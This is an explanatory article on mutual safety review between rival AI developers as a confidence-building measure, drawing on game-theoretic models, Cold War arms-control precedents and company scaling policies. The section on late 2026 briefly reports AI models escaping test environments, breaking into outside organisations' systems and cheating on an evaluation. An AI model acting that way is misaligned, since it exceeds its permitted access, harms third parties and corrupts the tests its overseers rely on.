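# Mutual safety review as a confidence-building measure between racing AI developers

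## What mutual safety review and confidence-building measures are

Mutual safety review is an arrangement in which competing AI developers inspect each other's safety work on agreed, reciprocal terms. The problem it is meant to solve can arise between just two companies, each of which says it would slow down if the other did. Neither can see what the other is training, so neither knows whether the other has slowed down or really plans to. Even if both are sincere, each has reason to keep going, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff to the other. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each side would hold back only if it were sure the other would too.

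Some people think inspection could supply the missing assurance, and cite how armed rivals opened parts of their military activity to each other during the Cold War. Others expect review to speed everyone up by showing each company how far ahead or behind it is. Others would use independent inspectors instead of rivals.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capability means what a model can do, whether or not its developer permits it. Frontier developers are in a race when each sets its pace by what it believes the others are doing and spends less time on testing and safeguards in order to keep up. Relative position means who is ahead in capability, and by how much.

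Restraint means deliberately slowing or limiting the development of capabilities. The companies have called it "pacing" since September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. The essay defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

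The safety work under review can include test results, incident records and how training is conducted. It can also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Informing, verifying and limiting

A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to reduce fear and miscalculation by showing each other what they are doing. It does not itself limit what they may build. The term comes from Cold War diplomacy. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which Puscas wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the standard UN definition, which covers planned procedures to prevent hostilities and escalation, lower military tension and build trust between countries. Puscas adds that these procedures build trust only if the parties develop and apply them jointly.

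Discussions of cooperation between AI companies often don't distinguish between measures that share information, measures that verify it and measures that limit what companies do. For instance, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists incident sharing and a coordinated pause in the same table of ways for companies to coordinate, although a company could report every incident to its rivals without ever pausing.

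Informing means handing over information and leaving the receiver to decide whether to believe it. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, called on others to do the same, and proposed the figure as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling number means progress. Publishing such figures might reassure a rival that no sudden jump is under way. It also reveals capability, and if two companies published comparable figures, each could see where it stood relative to the other.

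Verification means using evidence, rather than a party's word, to check that the party keeps a stated commitment. It requires a commitment precise enough to check and a way to detect breaches. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats verification as a central way to build confidence in compliance with international agreements. The paper sees some hope in monitoring hardware, because frontier AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, but it acknowledges that more efficient algorithms could weaken this method. European governments moved from notification toward verification over fifteen years, beginning with voluntary notice of military activities at Helsinki in 1975, then agreeing to verifiable measures at Stockholm in 1986 and on-site inspections under the Vienna Document of 1990.

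A limit restricts what a party may do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to restrict the size of new training runs, either mildly or to the point of a full stop, and stresses that each would need to verify that the other was complying. A developer can also set a limit for itself without an agreement. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

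Verification can also exist without a limit, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for four layers of internal controls and audits at each company. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not address the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the accord into an economic model of the race and finds that it leaves the pace unchanged, because the audits act on safety effort and not on speed. In the model, racing companies still put half of their computing power into research. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and the paper makes no claim about how well the audits will work. But the distinction between safety effort and speed holds without the model, since an auditor can confirm that a company follows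 its safety rules while the company trains as fast as it likes.

Mutual safety review begins as a way for companies to share information. It becomes verification only if they have first committed to something specific. The review itself does not limit what the companies do, so any slowdown would require a separate decision, by each company alone or by both together.

### The 2023 workshop

The idea of applying confidence-building measures to the newest AI models got an early and detailed treatment at a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published the proceedings. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though the text does not speak for those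 employers. The dangers they had in mind were mostly between states: accidents, unintended escalation, the spread of weapons. Since private companies build most of the models, however, they wrote the measures so that either governments or AI developers could adopt them. There were six:

1. hotlines between rivals for use in a crisis
2. sharing reports of incidents and near misses
3. published documents about each model, such as system cards
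4. watermarks and other ways of tracing where a piece of content came from
5. collaborative red teaming, along with table-top exercises that simulate an emergency
6. sharing evaluations and the datasets behind them

Hotlines and watermarks have little to do with reviewing a competitor's safety work. System cards, in which a developer describes a model's uses, limits and test results, come closer, but they only provide information. Shoker and colleagues note that the cards often describe a base model that outsiders cannot use, because the public version has had further safety training. This makes the findings hard for outsiders to reproduce. In a contest between adversaries, a developer may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down its model's capabilities. The proceedings therefore recommend backing the cards with collaborative red teaming.

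Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Collaborative red teaming is the workshop measure closest to mutual review, but both examples in the proceedings are large group events. One is a public evaluation planned for the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others taking part. The other is NATO's annual Locked Shields cyber exercise. Neither involves two competitors examining each other on reciprocal terms.

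Evaluation sharing would give developers common tests. The proceedings focus on refusals, the cases in which a model should decline to answer, and suggest that companies pool datasets of such cases so that everyone can measure refusals against the same benchmark. Small developers that cannot hire many outside experts would gain the most. However, American export rules restrict some weapons-related information, and a refusal can only cover a danger that somebody has already discovered.

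Incident sharing has precedents in aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Workshop participants left the main questions about it open: what counts as an incident, why a company would report one, and how to make reports accurate while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Other industries have handled these problems with anonymized data, trusted third parties, confidentiality agreements and security audits, and participants thought AI developers could do the same. They also thought incident sharing could start with just an informal meeting between companies whose staff already know each other.

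These proposals assume that safety can be separated from capability, an assumption that is important to mutual review. Shoker and colleagues use nuclear physics as an example. A model's ability to produce information about the subject is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. Research on one can advance without the other, so rivals can cooperate on safety and keep their performance research private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise identifies areas where sharing results widely would serve competing developers' own interests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a Cold War parallel, in which the United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

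The assumption fits a published method or a set of test questions well enough, but it fits the inspection of an actual model less well because, according to the workshop proceedings, red teaming an AI model often amounts to discovering its capabilities. A tester who finds that a rival's model can help design a dangerous chemical learns about both a hazard and the rival's progress in chemistry.

### Four depths of review

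How much a review reveals on either count depends on how much access the reviewer has. Access can be ranked in four levels.

On rung 1, each company tests a model that the other already offers to the public. The results are valuable because the reviewer chooses the tests and may find flaws that the developer's own tests were not designed to find. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. This kind of review shows how a finished product behaves under unfamiliar tests. It reveals little about capability that a paying customer could not find out and nothing about models still in training, so a company could do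 well on every test while developing its next model at full speed.

The two companies have also discussed making such testing a legal obligation. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a draft agreement under which each company would access the other's commercial models through the standard API and keep none of the data. The agreement was still a proposal in September 2026.

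Rung 2 is testing an unreleased model. In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed giving rivals a week or two with each new model before release so that "competitors can keep each other honest," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. This could improve safety because the reviewer may find a dangerous behavior while the developer can still hold the model back. The drawback is that the reviewer can run any benchmark it likes on a competitor's next product and learn how its own models compare before the public does, although it would not learn how the competitor built the model. Companies have been wary of going this far. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large developers exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, do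 not share unreleased models with one another.

On rung 3, the reviewer reads safety cases and incident records. Unlike questioning a model, reading these can show why the developer believes the system is safe, which assumptions that argument depends on, what has already gone wrong and what the company did about it. Anthropic tried something similar in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking harmful actions of their own accord was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR is not a competitor, so this was outside review rather than mutual review, but a rival could read the same kind of document.

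How much these documents disclose about capability depends on the developer's argument. A developer whose safety case rests on a model's inability to do something dangerous has to describe what the model can do. If the safety case rests on monitoring and security instead, the developer can disclose less about capability, but it does describe its defenses. Shoker and colleagues distinguish incident reports of new and dangerous abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from reports of large-scale misuse, such as spam campaigns. Only the first kind tells a competitor much about frontier capabilities. The least revealing option in their proceedings is to share procedures: minimum standards, or just the names of those who must approve a worrying capability. All these documents share the weakness that the developer wrote them, and a reader can find a gap in the reasoning more easily than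 an incident that was left out.

Rung 4 is the inspection of training runs and of how a company uses its models internally. A reviewer can compare what the company wrote with what it does, and can examine models that no one outside the company has seen. Amodei would give this access to third-party evaluators but not to competitors. His plan calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they could observe training, speak with staff, and inspect how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Giving a rival the same access would come close to full disclosure, revealing the scale of the next model, the methods behind it and perhaps its release date.

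A promise to slow down is a promise about training, and the reviewer looks at training directly only on rung 4. The access that could best verify a competitor's slowdown would therefore also reveal the most about where that competitor stands. Reviewers might learn less about the competitor's position if they monitored computing hardware from outside, without opening the model, or used an information barrier, a device or procedure that reports whether a condition is met but hides the underlying data.

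### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic has disclosed that its models also escaped supposedly sealed tests and got into outside organizations' systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August. After Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Within days of the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google, the two competitors it would most need to trust.

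## The case that reciprocal review can build trust for restraint

The case for mutual safety review rests on the claim that at least some frontier developers face an assurance problem, in which credible evidence of one company's restraint would give its rivals a reason to hold back too. It draws on research about AI companies and on older theories of how hostile states come to trust each other.

### Why careful companies might still race

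In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, believe that many AI companies would like to build safer systems than competition lets them. If one company cuts back on safety testing to move faster, its chances of finishing first go up and everyone else's go down, so the others cut back too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems.

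Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make safety failures expensive in older industries. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Their analysis assumes that being first is worth a fair amount, but they admit that this may be wrong, since companies that enter later can benefit from the leader's research.

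They also define cooperation as something less demanding than restraint. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, however hard it competes in other ways. Delaying a flagship model would usually cost a company more than that, so it would probably want stronger evidence about its rivals first.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

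- trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate
- a large shared gain if everyone cooperates
- low exposure, meaning a small loss if it cooperates and the others don't
- low advantage, meaning a small gain from cheating on others who cooperate
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates

Reciprocal review helps mainly by building trust. Askell and colleagues argue that openness can also reduce what a company stands to lose if others cheat, as well as its own temptation to cheat. They add that companies need ways to show each other that they are following appropriate norms.

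In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and many co-authors examined how AI developers can build trust by making claims that other parties can check. In their terms, a developer earns trust by giving evidence for its claims and is trustworthy if it does so routinely. A claim that no training run since March has used more than a stated amount of computing power is easier to check than "we train responsibly" because it gives a reviewer something specific to look for. Brundage and his co-authors don't think such claims are enough by themselves, and they note that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly.

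### How much trust is enough

An example with invented numbers shows how trust affects the decision. Two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows one developer's payoff for each outcome, and the other's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain, and a developer does worst if it restrains alone and falls behind. Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if it races, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if it races, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to be above 2/3.

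If a developer thinks its rival is as likely to race as not, racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and restraint only 2, so the developer will race. Both developers can reason this way even though both prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

Askell and colleagues give this calculation in general form, with the other four items on their list as its payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 5 instead of 4, or restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Lowering the value of either racing alone or racing together by 1 would have the same effect. Companies could therefore make restraint easier without learning anything new about each other, for instance by finding ways to lose less from a pause.

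### What a review has to detect

Suppose an AI developer has a rival that is either honest, meaning it will show restraint if it expects the same in return, or a cheat that will race whatever it has promised. The developer at first thinks the two are equally likely. It then carries out a review that honest rivals pass 90% of the time and cheats pass 30% of the time.

Out of 100 honest rivals and 100 cheats, 90 honest rivals and 30 cheats would pass the review. A rival that passes is therefore honest with probability 90/120, or 3/4. That is above 2/3, so the developer can restrain itself. A rival that fails is honest with probability 1/8, so a failed review makes the developer much more suspicious.

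If cheats pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the rival is honest only to 90/150, or 3/5. The developer trusts its rival more than before, but not enough to hold back, so it races even though the rival passed. How far a pass raises trust depends on how many times more often honest rivals pass than cheats do. A developer that starts from even odds needs a review that honest rivals pass more than twice as often as cheats. If it gives its rival only a one-in-three chance of being honest, they have to pass more than four times as often.

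Two weak reviews can sometimes replace a strong one. Suppose cheats pass each review 60% of the time and honest rivals pass 90% of the time. Then 36 out of 100 cheats pass two separate reviews, compared with 81 out of 100 honest rivals. A rival that passes both has about a 69% chance of being honest, just over the threshold. This only works if the second review tests something different, because a cheat that has learned to pass one test can probably pass a similar one. These pass rates are made up, and how well real safety tests distinguish honest developers from cheats is an empirical question.

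The review has to be mutual. Using the same numbers, suppose company A reviews company B and becomes 3/4 confident that B is honest, while B learns nothing new about A and stays at 1/2 confidence in A. Even an honest B will then race out of caution. A can predict this, so A should race too.

The companies also need to share their findings so that each knows whether it passed the other's review. If B keeps its findings about A private, an honest A knows only that it had a 90% chance of passing. Its confidence that B will show restraint is then 90% of 75%, or 67.5%, which is just above the threshold.

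### Costly reassurance

A company's willingness to undergo a review may also be evidence of its intentions. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) develops a theory of how states can overcome mistrust through costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would be less willing to take. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

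Extending the example shows what this would require of a review. Suppose a company loses 1 by opening up to inspection, through staff time and leaked secrets, and its rival will restrain itself if the company passes. An honest company gains 2 from passing, because it moves from joint racing, worth 2, to joint restraint, worth 4. With a 90% chance of passing, its expected gain is 1.8, which outweighs the loss of 1.

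Suppose that a cheat values racing alone at 5. It gains 3 from passing, since it can then race while its rival holds back. If it has a 30% chance of passing, its expected gain is only 0.9, and it turns the review down. Only honest companies then agree to be inspected, so the agreement gives a rival some reassurance before the review begins. But if cheats pass 60% of the time, their expected gain is 1.8, the same as an honest company's. A cheat would then accept any burden that an honest company would, so agreeing to a review would not show that a company is honest.

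A company that is cheating may have more to lose from inspection than an honest one, because it has a training run to hide. This favors deep access over shallow access. Even a company that planned to race could easily agree to let a competitor test a product already on sale, because it would give up little by doing so.

Some theorists doubt that signals of this kind can work, because they think states have to assume the worst about each other and so end up competing even when they mean well. Others reply that well-meaning states can always find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but not too risky to send. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. This is some evidence for the mechanism, although laboratory subjects don't face the pressure from investors and customers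 that companies do.

### Starting with small steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to build up to larger risks. He called it GRIT, also known as graduated reciprocation. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules. One side makes a conciliatory move without waiting for a negotiated deal. It announces the move publicly in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It keeps making such moves for a considerable time, even if no response comes at first, but takes bigger risks only if the other side reciprocates.

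A developer following these rules might give a competitor the incident records for a model already on the market. If the competitor did the same, the developer could offer the safety case for its next model, and the two could leave access to training runs until they had completed several exchanges. Askell and colleagues also favor increasing openness in stages, because neither side then has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. Kydd's theory suggests a limit to this approach, since a developer that gives up almost nothing can't prove much about its intentions. Early steps that require little sacrifice are therefore useful mainly if they lead to steps that require more.

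Osgood's supporters point to 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech, negotiators had agreed to set up a hotline.

By autumn the exchange was stalling. The article follows the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who blamed objections from West Germany and other allies and the approach of an American election. Etzioni also thought Washington faced a dilemma once Moscow began making its own offers, because failing to reciprocate would weaken the new spirit between the two countries, while reciprocating could mean losing control of the process. Neither country made a concession that would limit its later options, and the test ban treaty still allowed underground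 tests. The episode suggests that small steps can start an exchange of concessions between rivals, but it is weaker evidence that they lead to limits requiring real sacrifice.

In August 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked AI companies to safety-test their rivals' models. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reports that Zaremba linked the exercise to the broader question of how the industry sets standards for safety and collaboration. Zaremba expected competition to stay fierce, so his support for testing does not mean he thought it would slow companies down. He and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both wanted to test future models and hoped other companies would join in. Shortly after the exercise, though, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access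 to its models, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Zaremba said the two events were unrelated.

### When trust is not enough

In the example so far, a developer prefers joint restraint to racing alone. That changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then beats restraint by 1 when the rival is certain to restrain, and by 2 when the rival is certain to race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single play no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. Even if a developer confirmed through a perfect review that its rival would restrain, it would still do better by racing.

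Whether trust can help therefore depends on which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI*, which considers races between states, finds that advocates of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize, because the winner might lose control of its own AI or fail to dominate the others. In one of its tables, racing while the rival restrains is worth the same as joint restraint. With those payoffs, restraint still only ties with racing if the rival is certain to restrain, and is worse if there is any doubt. Trust can change the decision only if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint.

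Repetition can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that races today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each round is worth 4 to a developer if both restrain, 5 if it races alone, and 2 if both race. Both restrain until one of them races, and after that both race for good. A developer that breaks the restraint gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so racing brings no net gain as long as the chance of each further round is at least about 33%. This assumes that the rival notices immediately. If the developer can race for two rounds before its rival notices, the chance has to be at least about 58%. Regular review would help by shortening the time a developer could race undetected.

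Mistakes make this harder. In the earlier example, honest developers failed 10% of their reviews. If the results are independent, two honest developers would both pass five rounds in a row only about 35% of the time, so a rule that ended cooperation after one failure would often end it by accident. Askell and colleagues point out some forgiveness can prevent an error from starting a spiral of distrust, but a cheat can exploit that forgiveness for a while.

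Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a game played only once. A company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to care whether its rivals cooperated afterwards.

A penalty of 2 for racing while the rival holds back would lower the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 and restore the threshold of 2/3. To have the same average effect, the penalty has to be about 2.9 if a review catches only 70% of cheats, and 5 if it catches 40%. A weaker review therefore requires harsher penalties, which competitors may be less willing to accept.

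It is also unclear who would impose penalties for cheating. A company can stop cooperating with a rival that cheats, but it can't fine that rival. Askell and colleagues compare two industry self-regulation programs in the United States, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the program and impose meaningful sanctions.

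### Company commitments that depend on rivals

AI companies already have policies for changing their behavior in response to a competitor's. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed what it would do if another project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) first. If that project is safety-conscious and shares OpenAI's values, OpenAI promised, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." To keep this promise, OpenAI would need to know how advanced and how careful the other project was.

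The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Evidence about rivals could therefore lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards, a possibility that supporters of review have to take into account.

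Anthropic has gone furthest in making delay depend on its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

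Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The appendix is also part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Its provisions on delay concern "highly capable" models. A model meets that description if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The appendix describes three situations:

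- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
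- Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The provision on competitors with strong safety arguments closely resembles the assurance problem, since Anthropic promises to be careful if it can be confident that the others are. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Mutual review of safety cases could supply the evidence this provision requires. But the evidence must be strong and cover all the relevant competitors, so a single company that refused to be reviewed could keep the provision from applying.

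The provision on Anthropic's lead depends on relative position instead. A review showing that Anthropic is far ahead could lead it to delay, but one revealing a close competitor could end the delay, which is one way review might make the race worse. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can revise it again. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, including in circumstances the policy doesn't cover.

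### Coordinated pausing

These policies leave each company to decide by itself when to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a common trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work too.
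4. The developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume work only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize a pause among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions, or the law could require them to pause. In the fourth, mutual auditing, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree in advance to pause if any model fails.

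Suppose companies A and B hire the same auditor, and the auditor finds that A's new model can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. A stops the work that produced this ability, and B stops similar work even though its own model passed. Both study the problem, add safeguards, and resume once they meet the agreed threshold. Because B pauses too, A loses less ground than it would by pausing alone, so it has less reason to hide the problem. The shared auditor also holds both companies to the same standard, so neither can avoid a pause by testing its own model carelessly.

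But the companies in this version don't inspect each other, so each has to trust the auditor to judge the other's model. The tests also show only when a pause should begin, so someone would need to inspect B's training to confirm that B had stopped.

Support for shared safety thresholds now extends to senior staff at AI companies. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for voluntary slowdowns and for shared thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

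A pausing agreement could also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main obstacles to their scheme. The problem is greatest for versions that rely on a private agreement, including the one with a shared auditor, and smallest for the version in which a government orders the pause.

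## The case that review can make the race worse

A company that reviews a rival's safety work may also learn how capable the rival's models are and how the rival builds them, and either could make a race more dangerous. If the company finds that it is just behind, it may skip precautions to overtake. Learning the rival's methods may also help it catch up, which leaves the rival less room to be careful.

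*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger from learning a rival's position. In the model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI competition respond to it.

### How the model works

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

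Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival with a safe AI gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how bad the rival's victory is for the team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The smaller µ is, the more ground a team can gain by dropping precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its. If µ is 3, doing so closes only a third of the gap between them.

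Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They do this under three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

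s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the follower gains by undercutting it. The leader is therefore limited to a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 (the maximum) if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for losing. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.4. The follower could then win only by going below 0.2, and it has no reason to try because losing is worth 0.2. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

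The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In a tie, neither team can take any safety precautions without falling behind. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution if its lead is 0.5 or more. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it promises to delay a highly capable model only while the company has a significant lead.

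### Secrecy compared with disclosure

If no team knows even its own capability, all teams choose the same safety level, which for two teams is µ/(2e), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition when they wrote, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful than weak ones, because they can expect to win without skimping on safety, while weak teams have little chance of winning unless they do. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

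For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give the following overall chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but companies considering mutual review already know a good deal about their own models. For them, the relevant comparison is between knowing only their own capabilities and knowing everyone's. Disclosure reduces the risk when µ is 1 and roughly doubles it when µ is 3. Armstrong and colleagues note as an exception that full disclosure can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low.

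When capabilities are private, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ grows, it becomes unlikely that every team is weak, but close races remain fairly common.

Disclosure could greatly increase the risk of disaster when both companies are strong. Suppose µ is 3, enmity is 0.5, and the companies have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If each knows only its own capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If they learn from a review that they are only 0.1 apart, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

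Suppose the companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Without a review, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 because it can't rule out a strong rival. After a review reveals the gap, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero. Whether review helps therefore depends on if it reveals a close race or a wide gap, and the companies have to agree to it before they know which.

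Adding more companies makes a close race more likely. With µ at 3 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under full disclosure from 16% to 33%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a related 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more competitors shifts more of a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

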